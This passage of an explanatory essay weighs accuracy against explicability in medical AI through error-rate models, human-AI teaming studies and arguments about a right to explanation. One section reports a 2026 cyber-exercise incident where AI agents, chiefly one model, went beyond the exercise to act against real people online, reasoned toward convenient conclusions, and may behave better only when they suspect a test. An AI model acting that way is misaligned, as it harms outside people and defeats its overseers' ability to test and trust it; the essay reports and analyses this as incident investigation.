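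It may seem impossible to know the rate of modes that nobody has seen, but there is a simple way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a mode produces λ errors a year on average, the chance that it produces none in T years is e^(−λT), and the chance that it produces exactly one is λT × e^(−λT). The second is λT times the first. Adding up over all modes gives

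expected number of modes seen exactly once = T × total rate of the modes not yet seen.

If A's engineers sort a year's errors by cause and find 100 causes that each produced a single error, they should expect about 100 errors next year from causes that are new to them. Nobody can sort B's errors by cause, so the hospital can't make this estimate for B. The estimate assumes that next year's scans resemble this year's, so it can't account for new causes of error introduced by a new type of scanner.

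B's repair rate can be above zero because engineers may eventually find a cause once they have enough cases, as happened with the 737. In the table, we assume that they explain and repair 10% of B's remaining errors each year, compared with 40% of A's.

| Year | A's errors | B's errors | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 900 | 3,200 | 1,900 |
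| 3 | 720 | 810 | 3,920 | 2,710 |
| 4 | 432 | 729 | 4,352 | 3,439 |
| 5 | 259 | 656 | 4,611 | 4,095 |
| 6 | 156 | 590 | 4,767 | 4,686 |
| 7 | 93 | 531 | 4,860 | 5,217 |

A makes fewer errors per year than B from year three, when it makes 720 and B makes 810. But by the end of year two, A has made 1,300 more errors than B, and its total stays higher until year seven. A hospital that expects to replace its software after five years should still choose B, which will have made about 500 fewer errors by then. For A's total to fall to B's within five years, A's repair rate would have to be about 47%, and within three years about 72%.

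With a repair rate r, a system that makes E errors in its first year makes a total of

E × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) ÷ r

in n years, which approaches E ÷ r if the system stays in use indefinitely. That limit is 5,000 for A and 10,000 for B. If A's repair rate were only 20%, its limit would also be 10,000, and its running total would never fall below B's.

| A's repair rate | First year in which A makes fewer errors than B | First year in which A's running total is lower |
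|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | never |
| 30% | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |

Both systems' error rates would probably fall more slowly than a constant repair rate implies. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in 1964 that the average failure rate of several kinds of machine fell by about the same proportion each time their total operating time doubled. The first doubling might take a year, but the next would take two years and the one after that four, so improvement slows down. Engineers also tend to find the most common causes first, and some errors, such as those on borderline scans, have no cause that anyone could repair. If a fifth of each system's original errors can't be repaired, and the repair rates apply only to the rest, A can never go below 400 errors a year or B below 200, and A's running total of errors always stays higher than B's.

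The hospital could avoid much of the early loss by using both systems. B would read the scans for the first two years while A read the same scans in the background, with no effect on patients, and engineers fixed the errors they found in A. The hospital would switch to A in year three. Over seven years, patients would suffer 1,900 errors from B and 1,660 from A, a total of 3,560, compared with 4,860 from A alone and 5,217 from B alone. The hospital would have to pay for both systems, record A's answers, and compare them with the diagnoses doctors eventually confirm. It would also have to resist switching early if B made a spectacular mistake.

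### Repair without an explanation

Knowing the cause of an error helps less in repairing a neural network than in repairing an aircraft. A mechanic can replace a faulty valve without changing the rest of the aircraft, but retraining a network may change all of its weights.

Retraining can remove a failure that nobody has explained. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models. Claude found them by repeated testing, which requires a way to measure the failure but not an explanation of its origin. The fixes improved the scores for each behaviour without making the models less capable, and the best of them also worked on tests that Claude had not used in its search and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

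This is a serious problem for the case for A. The hospital may not understand B's errors, but it has a list of them with the correct diagnoses, and B's makers can add those scans to the training data. If retraining cut B's errors by 30% a year, A would not make fewer errors than B until year six, and A's running total of errors would never fall below B's. The advantage of explicable errors in the table therefore depends on how much more engineers can reduce errors when they know the cause than when they simply retrain.

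Retraining can also introduce failures, so the formula for the new failure rate needs a term for them. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it noted that they did somewhat worse than earlier models in some respects in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions its chatbot receives, while it worked on a training fix for later models. If a retrained A loses 800 old errors and gains 100 new ones, its net repair rate is 35%. The hospital can look for new errors by running each version on old scans that the previous version read correctly, but this will miss errors on kinds of scan that aren't in the collection.

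Engineers who know that biopsy clips cause false alarms can test the new version of the system on scans with clips, and predict that the repair will hold for patients whose scans weren't used to develop or test it. If they don't know the cause, they know only that the new version does better on the cases they tried.

### Replaying a case with one fact changed

Unlike the NTSB, investigators of AI failures can rerun a failure with one circumstance changed, for example by removing the biopsy clip from a misread scan. This lets them test experimentally whether that circumstance was a contributing factor, as Annex 13 defines it. Two organisations did this after an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

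UK AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. It stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

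The first report listed contributing factors much as the NTSB would. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to complete without breaking its limits. Nobody had built live monitoring for the exercise or told the agents not to use the internet in this way. But Mythos 5 also went beyond its limits in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

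A more natural explanation was that the model had made an honest mistake. In its written reasoning, it had described the people it was dealing with as characters in the exercise. If it acted because it thought they were fictional, telling it that they were real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by going back to a point just before a key step. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The UK AISI team edited this summary to add statements indicating that the person concerned was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model carry on, while another program simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing could reach the internet. They tried nine different numbers of statements, from none to 16, with 25 runs of each. Separately,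 they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation.

After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet when carrying out the task, it continued in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. It continued in only 3 of 25 runs once the team added a section explicitly telling it not to. A mistaken belief therefore can't explain why the model continued, since it did so under conditions in which it could state the truth.

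Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument from the models' answers about whether the person was real, and all 15 were arguments that the person was simulated. In about one answer in eight, for example, Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 on the system's clock as a sign of a fictional world, although it was 2026. Random confusion would also have produced some bad arguments that the person was real. Lack of ability is also an unlikely cause, because less capable models from the same company made fewer such arguments.

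Anthropic had used the same method a month earlier on separate incidents in its own tests, including one with Mythos 5. In July, it had said that its models seemed to have acted because they believed their targets were part of a simulation. After the fuller analysis in September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. At one point in the Mythos 5 case, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

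Where the information appeared mattered a great deal. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, and varied how far before a harmful step the reminder appeared.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the step | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. This could also help explain why two experiments seem to conflict. In Anthropic's, one unmistakable line saying that a target was on the public internet made the model give up its original route in every run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In UK AISI's, 16 statements did not stop the model. Anthropic's line came immediately before the decision, while UK AISI's statements were part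 of a long summary. But the experiments concerned different incidents, so some other difference between them could equally be the cause.

Replays have weaknesses that crash investigations don't. The invented responses may not resemble the real ones, and a model that detects this may behave differently. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main replay results. A replay that starts in the middle also includes everything the model had already done, so it may show that the model tends to continue a course of action without showing why the model began it. Both organisations also used other models to classify thousands of outputs, and people could only partly check this work.

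Even a perfect replay would not reveal where the tendency came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training. Anthropic had access but could not find a single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but these did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of Järviniemi and colleagues' suspicion. Much like the NTSB with the 787 battery, the investigators know a good deal about what happened and what makes it more or less likely, but not what started it. By the definition used here, the failure is partly explicable, because the replays allow some predictions about when it would recur.

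### Whether the repair worked

Later models from Anthropic did much better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a separate test with 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 reached the most serious prohibited step in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, another newer model. If the test reflects real use, the problem has been largely fixed.

UK AISI and Anthropic interpret the improvement differently, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.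 If the newer models behave well only when they suspect a test, the true repair rate could be close to zero.

If Anthropic had found the cause of the failures in training, removed it and retrained an otherwise identical model, a fall in the failure rate would be much harder to attribute to test recognition, provided that both models were equally likely to suspect they were being tested. Without a known cause to remove, the companies are comparing models that differ in many ways at once.

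The same test shows that failures can become more common from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's models, the share of runs that reached the most serious step rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. But when GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, and a more capable model can overcome more obstacles. An early version can therefore have a failure mode that doesn't appear until a later version is capable enough to overcome those obstacles.

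Both organisations acted without waiting for an explanation. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) in August, while it was still analysing the incidents, and by September it had tightened its monitoring and the isolation of its tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is the principle behind the 787's steel box applied to AI.

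### Who should investigate AI failures

Aviation's methods depend on records and institutions that AI mostly lacks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for supplying the records. It divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into features of the system, such as its training data; features of the situation, such as hidden instructions on a web page; and errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper recommends that developers and the organisations that use agents keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Laws that require companies to report incidents don't by themselves guarantee that the material will still exist when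 someone investigates.

Independence is harder to supply. UK AISI investigated a failure in its own test and Anthropic investigated its own model, as if the airline and the manufacturer had each reported on a crash. They exchanged findings, and each published its own analysis. Both also turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records of the earlier incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information, at first for eight weeks. UK AISI is sharing its records with METR for a review of the July incident. These arrangements bring in outsiders, as the NTSB does, but they depend on agreements that a company can refuse to sign, whereas the NTSB has a legal right to the wreckage.

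AI companies could immediately copy a practice from aviation, where a preliminary report under Annex 13 normally gives only the facts and the final report gives the cause. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose the incidents, which was reasonable, but its first report also included an explanation of why they had happened, which it later withdrew. An early explanation is risky because engineers may start to repair the wrong thing, as they did with the Comet.

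Fully investigating every ordinary error would also take far too long. If an engineer needs a day to trace one misread scan, tracing all of A's 2,000 errors would take about nine years of work. The hospital can investigate a random sample instead. In a sample of 200, a cause behind 10% of A's errors would appear about 20 times. A cause behind 1% would appear twice on average, with about a 12% chance of not appearing at all. One engineer could therefore find most of the causes worth repairing in about a year, but A's errors are supposed to fall by 40% in that time, so two or three engineers would be more realistic.

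## Catching errors before they cause harm

A misread scan hurts a patient only if nobody corrects it before a doctor acts on it. The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that people notice and correct in time, so

errors that reach patients = errors made × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose radiologists check the software's readings and catch 70% of A's errors, because they know which kinds of scan cause them, but only 20% of B's. Then 600 of A's 2,000 errors a year reach patients, compared with 800 of B's 1,000. A is safer even though it errs twice as often. If radiologists still catch 20% of B's errors, A is safer whenever they catch more than 60% of A's. If they caught half of B's errors, they would have to catch more than 75% of A's for A to be safer.

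A gap as wide as 70% to 20% is possible because radiologists who know the causes of A's errors know where to look. Suppose that 1,400 of A's errors fall on 10,000 scans that staff can recognise in advance, so about one in seven of these readings is wrong. If a careful second look always reveals an error, checking all 10,000 catches 70% of A's errors. With B, staff would have to pick scans at random, so 10,000 second looks would catch only about 100 errors, or 10%. They would need 20,000 to catch 20%.

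Second looks can also do harm, because radiologists sometimes overrule a correct reading. If they overrule one in every 200 correct readings they review, the checks add 43 new errors with A and 99 with B. The new errors hardly matter for A, where the checks caught 1,400 errors, but they cancel about half the benefit for B, where the checks caught only 200.

### Checks designed for human mistakes

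Most workplaces already have ways to catch mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders mention copy-editing, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts, as well as the checks in casinos and operating theatres. Such checks work better when mistakes cluster or come with signs of doubt, as human mistakes often do.

Schneier and Sanders thought that the errors of early 2025 language models neither clustered in difficult topics nor came with signs of uncertainty. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, so a reviewer who carefully checked only the difficult passages would miss many errors.

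Nobody seems to have tested these claims directly on the models of late 2026, and the related evidence is mixed. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more erratic the longer models worked, which fits the claim that errors are hard to anticipate. But different models often give the same wrong answer, so some questions must be hard for AI in general, even if people wouldn't guess which ones. A model's confidence is harder to judge. Many current models write out their reasoning, which could reveal doubt, but that reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

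In software that reads scans, a score just below the cut-off is one sign of a close call, but an unreliable one. At Johns Hopkins, the AI gave little warning of most of the cancers that the screening missed.

As one remedy, Schneier and Sanders propose training models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily. This might raise the catch rate without reducing the number of errors. It could also lower the catch rate, because a reviewer may overlook a plausible mistake but is unlikely to miss an absurd one, such as advice to eat rocks.

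### Why a less accurate system can be the better teammate

An error boundary is the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. People who know the boundary can accept the system's answers on one side and do the work themselves on the other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn this boundary, using an online game in which an AI called Marvin judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective. A player who accepts Marvin's answer earns 4 cents if the answer is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. A player can also press a button that always gives the correct answer but earns nothing. The rule for what makes an object defective is random, so players can't learn to judge the objects themselves. They can only learn which kinds of objects Marvin gets wrong, such as small circles.

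The payoffs show how a less accurate system can be more useful. If Marvin is right 80% of the time and fails only on small circles, a player who knows this accepts every other answer and earns an average of

0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Suppose another AI is right 90% of the time but errs at random. The best a player can do is accept everything, which earns

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents.

The player earns less with the random AI than with Marvin, even though the random AI makes half as many errors. B likewise makes half as many errors as A. The random AI would have to be right 96% of the time to be worth as much as Marvin.

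Players learned the boundary, but slowly. One player discovered that Marvin failed on small red circles, kept losing money on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour made no difference. Most of this player's wrong choices came before round 45. Players also did better when a single rule, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two rules.

Randomness in Marvin's errors harmed players' choices more. In versions where Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, more and more players still learned to make the best choice. But the share who made the best choice stayed close to half in a version where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest.

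These experiments had only 25 players per version, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, so ordinary users may learn less well. Real error boundaries are also likely to be fuzzy. Biopsy clips, for example, make false alarms more likely but far from certain, and false alarms also occur on scans without clips. Users would need a much clearer pattern to catch 70% of errors.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers weigh a small loss of accuracy against the mistakes that an unpredictable system causes its users to make. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* still described research comparing different patterns of AI errors as scarce, so the hospital has to measure the catch rates of A and B itself to make that comparison.

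### Updates that move the errors

Knowing where a system makes errors helps people only while the pattern of errors stays the same. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

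The researchers tested this with Marvin. An update after 75 of 150 rounds raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. Marvin might, for example, have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players did better than people who kept the original Marvin. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. They did worse than people who kept the original, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong. Their performance eventually settled again, so some of the loss may be temporary.

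Developers can measure the risk before they release an update, using

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update adds no new errors. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained on 200 examples with updated versions trained on 5,000, for predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The updated versions performed better, but their average compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few commercial updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption. The researchers also penalized new errors during training, which improved compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

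The hospital would face this problem each time engineers repaired A. Suppose a year's repairs reduce A's errors from 2,000 to 1,200, but retraining changes where many of the remaining errors occur, so the catch rate drops from 70% to 40%. The number of errors reaching patients then rises from 600 to 720.

Even repairs that don't move errors elsewhere can reduce errors more than they reduce harm. Errors with a clear cause are the easiest for engineers to repair and for radiologists to catch. If radiologists would have caught all 800 of the errors that engineers remove, the repairs save work without protecting any patients. Radiologists catch 600 of the remaining 1,200 errors, and the other 600 reach patients, as before. The hospital can't estimate how many errors will reach patients by combining A's repair rate with the original catch rate, because the repairs may remove the errors that radiologists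 were most likely to catch.

### How accuracy changes the reviewer

Reviewers may also become less careful as a system improves. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) uses this point to answer writers such as London, who put accuracy first. Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about results should often want explanations, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and the results depend on how that person uses the system.

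The example closest to the hospital's choice is a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and they spent less time on the task. Per 100 candidates, the weaker AI makes 25 errors and the better one makes 15. Even if recruiters with the better AI caught none of its errors, those with the weaker AI would have to catch more than 40% of its errors to end up with fewer, and a larger share if they overruled any of its correct answers.

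This complicates the case for A, whose errors are easier to catch partly because they are more frequent, which keeps radiologists alert. If the hospital made A as accurate as B, radiologists might catch a smaller share of A's errors, even though the causes were just as well known.

People can also rely on a system too little. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman reports that people were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. Switching to the AI's answer in the other 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy, so either they switched on the wrong reviews or the AI did worse than usual on the reviews they saw.

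Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues found that people who believed an AI was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who believed it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. A hospital that publishes the error rates of A and B shouldn't expect radiologists to adjust their checking to match.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results after all this, its results give no reason to object to it. The argument therefore shows that the hospital can't decide by comparing error rates of 2% and 1%, but not that it should choose A.

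### Testing people and AI together

The most direct way to find the catch rate is to give reviewers cases in which the software is known to be wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes such a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They worked with no AI help, an AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the estimate and the notes. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

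Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's estimates than without them when the estimates were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. They often misjudged cases that were easy for people working alone, so they failed to correct the AI and its estimates also made their own judgement worse. Later analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and the researchers don't think laziness was the reason.

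These percentages describe ratings of concern, mostly by students, not the number of patients harmed. They don't imply that the AI does more harm than good. If an accurate estimate improved performance by 60% and a misleading one worsened it by 108%, the AI would help on average as long as it was right more than about 64% of the time. Morey and colleagues object that such averages can hide rare disasters.

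A radiologist's ability to read scans unaided is a poor guide to how often they will catch the software's errors. If 95% of radiologists would spot a tumour on their own, far fewer might spot it after the software has called the scan normal. A hospital therefore has to test radiologists with the software's answer on the screen. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* notes that studies comparing AI with doctors remain common but reveal little about how doctors perform with its help.

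### When explanations make errors harder to catch

Showing reviewers how a system works may not help them catch more errors. In the nursing test, notes highlighting relevant data did little to help. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the AI's estimate, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

Explanations can even make people worse at catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments at Microsoft Research in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

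People who saw a short version of the model's formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But in three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's workings corrected its overestimate of an unusual apartment's price less than people who didn't. In the other experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared.

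People who saw a model's formula corrected its price estimate for an unusual apartment less than people who didn't. Nigam Shah, interviewed by Stanford HAI, attributes this to false trust in a model that people think they understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect instead that the formula distracted people from the apartment's unusual number of bathrooms, and their last experiment supports them. When a message in red warned people that the apartment was unusual, both groups corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. On ordinary apartments, people also followed the short, visible formula no more closely than a long, hidden one. If they had trusted the visible formula more, they presumably would have followed it more closely.

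A newer experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a job application letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half had watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Those who watched the longer video found the assistant easier to use but left more mistakes in their letters. They also seemed to accept more of the faulty suggestions, although the researchers looked for this only after seeing the main result. The letters were otherwise equally good. A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the finding needs a larger test.

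Some explanations do help. Buijsman cites an experiment by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. In other studies, explanations designed to make an answer quicker to check reduced over-reliance. General-purpose explanations that listed which factors had influenced the AI most helped little.

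### What a reviewer needs to know

These experiments suggest that reviewers benefit most from knowing where a system fails and having a quick way to check a doubtful answer. Knowing how the system works helps them less and can distract them from the case in front of them. Engineers, though, may need that knowledge to find the system's weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue it. The people estimating prices needed the warning but not the formula.

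A's developers could do the same for radiologists. If engineers know that A fails on scans with a certain kind of implant, the software can display a warning on those scans and show the part of the image that tends to cause the error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes that developers tell users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. The warnings have to be selective, since radiologists will probably start to ignore a message that appears on every scan.

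B's developers can offer a weaker version of this without explaining any error. Suppose tests show that 30% of B's errors fall on the 20% of scans that come from older machines. Nobody can predict which of those scans B will misread, but checking all 20,000 of them would catch 300 errors, compared with 200 if staff chose the same number of scans at random. That would leave 700 errors to reach patients, still more than A's 600, though a slightly lower catch rate for A would reverse the order.

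The hospital can also change when radiologists see the software's answer. Asking them to record their own reading first might make them less likely to overlook an odd case, as it seems to have done in the apartment experiments. But people who have committed to an answer may refuse to change it, as with the hotel reviews. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers expected.

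### When no person reviews the output

If the software's reading goes straight into a patient's treatment, the catch rate is close to zero for both systems, so nearly all of A's 2,000 errors and B's 1,000 reach patients, and B is better. Knowing which scans A tends to misread can still help if the hospital programs the software to send them to a radiologist. If the 10,000 scans that account for 1,400 of A's errors go to radiologists who misread 3% of them, 600 errors remain from A and the radiologists add 300. The total of 900 is slightly fewer than B's 1,000, but the hospital has to pay for 10,000 human readings.

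An organisation can also automate only the answers that do little harm if they are wrong. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays claims that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without seeing the AI's advice, so nobody is refused payment because a reviewer missed an AI error. The hospital can't do the same by letting the software clear scans that look normal, because a missed cancer is the error it most wants to avoid.

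A radiologist and the software can also read every scan separately, with a follow-up examination if either finds something suspicious. Buijsman cites a Swedish breast-screening study in which this arrangement found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did. Neither reader checks the other, so the software can't mislead the radiologist, and nobody has to understand its errors. The number of missed cancers depends on how often both readers miss the same one.

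Strange errors can be an advantage here. Suppose that 1,000 of the patients have cancer and the radiologist misses 200 of them. If the software misses 100 cancers, independently of the radiologist, both miss about 20. If 60 of the software's 100 misses are small, faint tumours that the radiologist also misses, 60 patients go undiagnosed. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* likewise attributes the success of teams in breast screening and other imaging to errors that rarely coincide. But either reader can raise a false alarm, so more healthy women may have to return for further tests.

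## Whether an inexplicable harm is worse in itself

Hidden defects, repairs, missed checks and lost trust all change how many patients get hurt, so the hospital can include them in its estimates. Suppose it has, and two women then suffer the same injury. A missed a tumour in one, B missed a tumour of the same size in the other, and both women were diagnosed eight months late. Investigators can tell the first woman why it happened, but they can tell the second only that they looked for a cause and did not find one. If the lack of an explanation makes no difference to any future patient, has the second woman suffered a worse harm?

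### Counting every harm alike

Her tumour is the same size whether or not anyone can explain why the software missed it. If the hospital still gives B's errors a weight above two, it will choose A, and other patients will have 1,000 more scans misread each year.

A patient who doesn't know which scans each system misreads faces a 2% risk of a misreading with A and a 1% risk with B. If she cares only about getting a correct reading, she will prefer B, and so will everyone else in the waiting room. A hospital that installs A because its errors are explicable would be overriding the preference of all these patients.

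Injured people and bereaved families often badly want to know what happened. But counting an inexplicable error as more than two explicable ones implies that the lack of an explanation does more harm than the misreading itself, which is hard to believe of a missed cancer. If an explanation is worth a tenth as much to patients as avoiding the injury, the weight is 1.1, and B's 1,000 errors count as 1,100.

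An explicable harm can also give the victim a stronger complaint. If engineers know that A misreads scans with a certain implant, and the hospital uses A on those scans without extra checks, an injured patient can object that the hospital knew about the problem. The risk may also be unfairly distributed. In the earlier example, A misread 1,400 of the 10,000 recognisable scans, so those patients faced a 14% risk, compared with about 0.7% for everyone else. B's errors might be just as concentrated in a group that nobody has identified, but the hospital would not be knowingly exposing that group to a higher risk.

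### The argument from unexplained treatments

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended putting accuracy ahead of explicability in 2019 by pointing out how little doctors understand about treatments they already use. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

London thinks this is reasonable because medical theories are often less reliable than trials. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more lung cancer than those who did not take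 the supplements, and more of them died.

Critics of opaque models often cite a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care, a different task that nobody had tested it on.

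Doctors don't give extra weight to unexplained failures, which are a closer comparison to B's errors than unexplained successes like aspirin and lithium. Some patients react badly to a drug for reasons nobody can find, and a death from such a reaction counts as one death in a trial. Software differs from a drug in that an update can change how it works, which is a good reason to test each new version but not to give its errors extra weight.

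Hatherley and colleagues reply that the comparison with drugs refutes only a total ban on opaque systems. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", and they argue that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too, since doctors may reject or misinterpret a system they don't understand. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologists would then judge themselves. For that purpose, understanding why the software flagged an area may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

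These are all claims about what happens to patients. They are reasons for the hospital to measure trust and catch rates carefully, but not to count one missed tumour for more than another. London also objects to less accurate models only when no other benefit to patients makes up for the risk. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which systems help patients most.

### Reasons for decisions

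Other philosophers think people should get explanations even if these don't improve outcomes. Jongepier and Keymolen note in *Explanation and agency* that most work on explainable AI has been about what explanations are and how to build them into systems, and much less has been about why anyone should have a right to one.

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) begins her answer in *The Right to Explanation* by comparing the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of, with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009, the city introduced a model to identify poor teachers and used the results when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the firings.

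Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules that govern them, adapt to those rules and contest mistakes. This interest is especially important in institutions that people can't avoid and that have power over their lives. Such institutions owe people an explanation of the rules and the reasons for them, if the burden of providing it is tolerable.

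The explanation doesn't have to describe every step of a decision. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian system that sent people notices claiming they had been overpaid welfare benefits. It treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly throughout the year, so it often wrongly flagged seasonal workers. Once people learned the general method, they could correct the mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

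In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) bases the demand for transparency on people's control over their own lives, but thinks partial explanations are enough. For example, a rejected job applicant may learn that their references were unconvincing, but not what happened in the committee members' brains.

These arguments apply only weakly to scans, because a patient can do much less with an explanation than a teacher or a welfare claimant can. A patient who doubts a reading needs a second reading more than an explanation of the first. Patients also have an interest in knowing why the hospital chose B, and the hospital can tell them that B made half as many errors.

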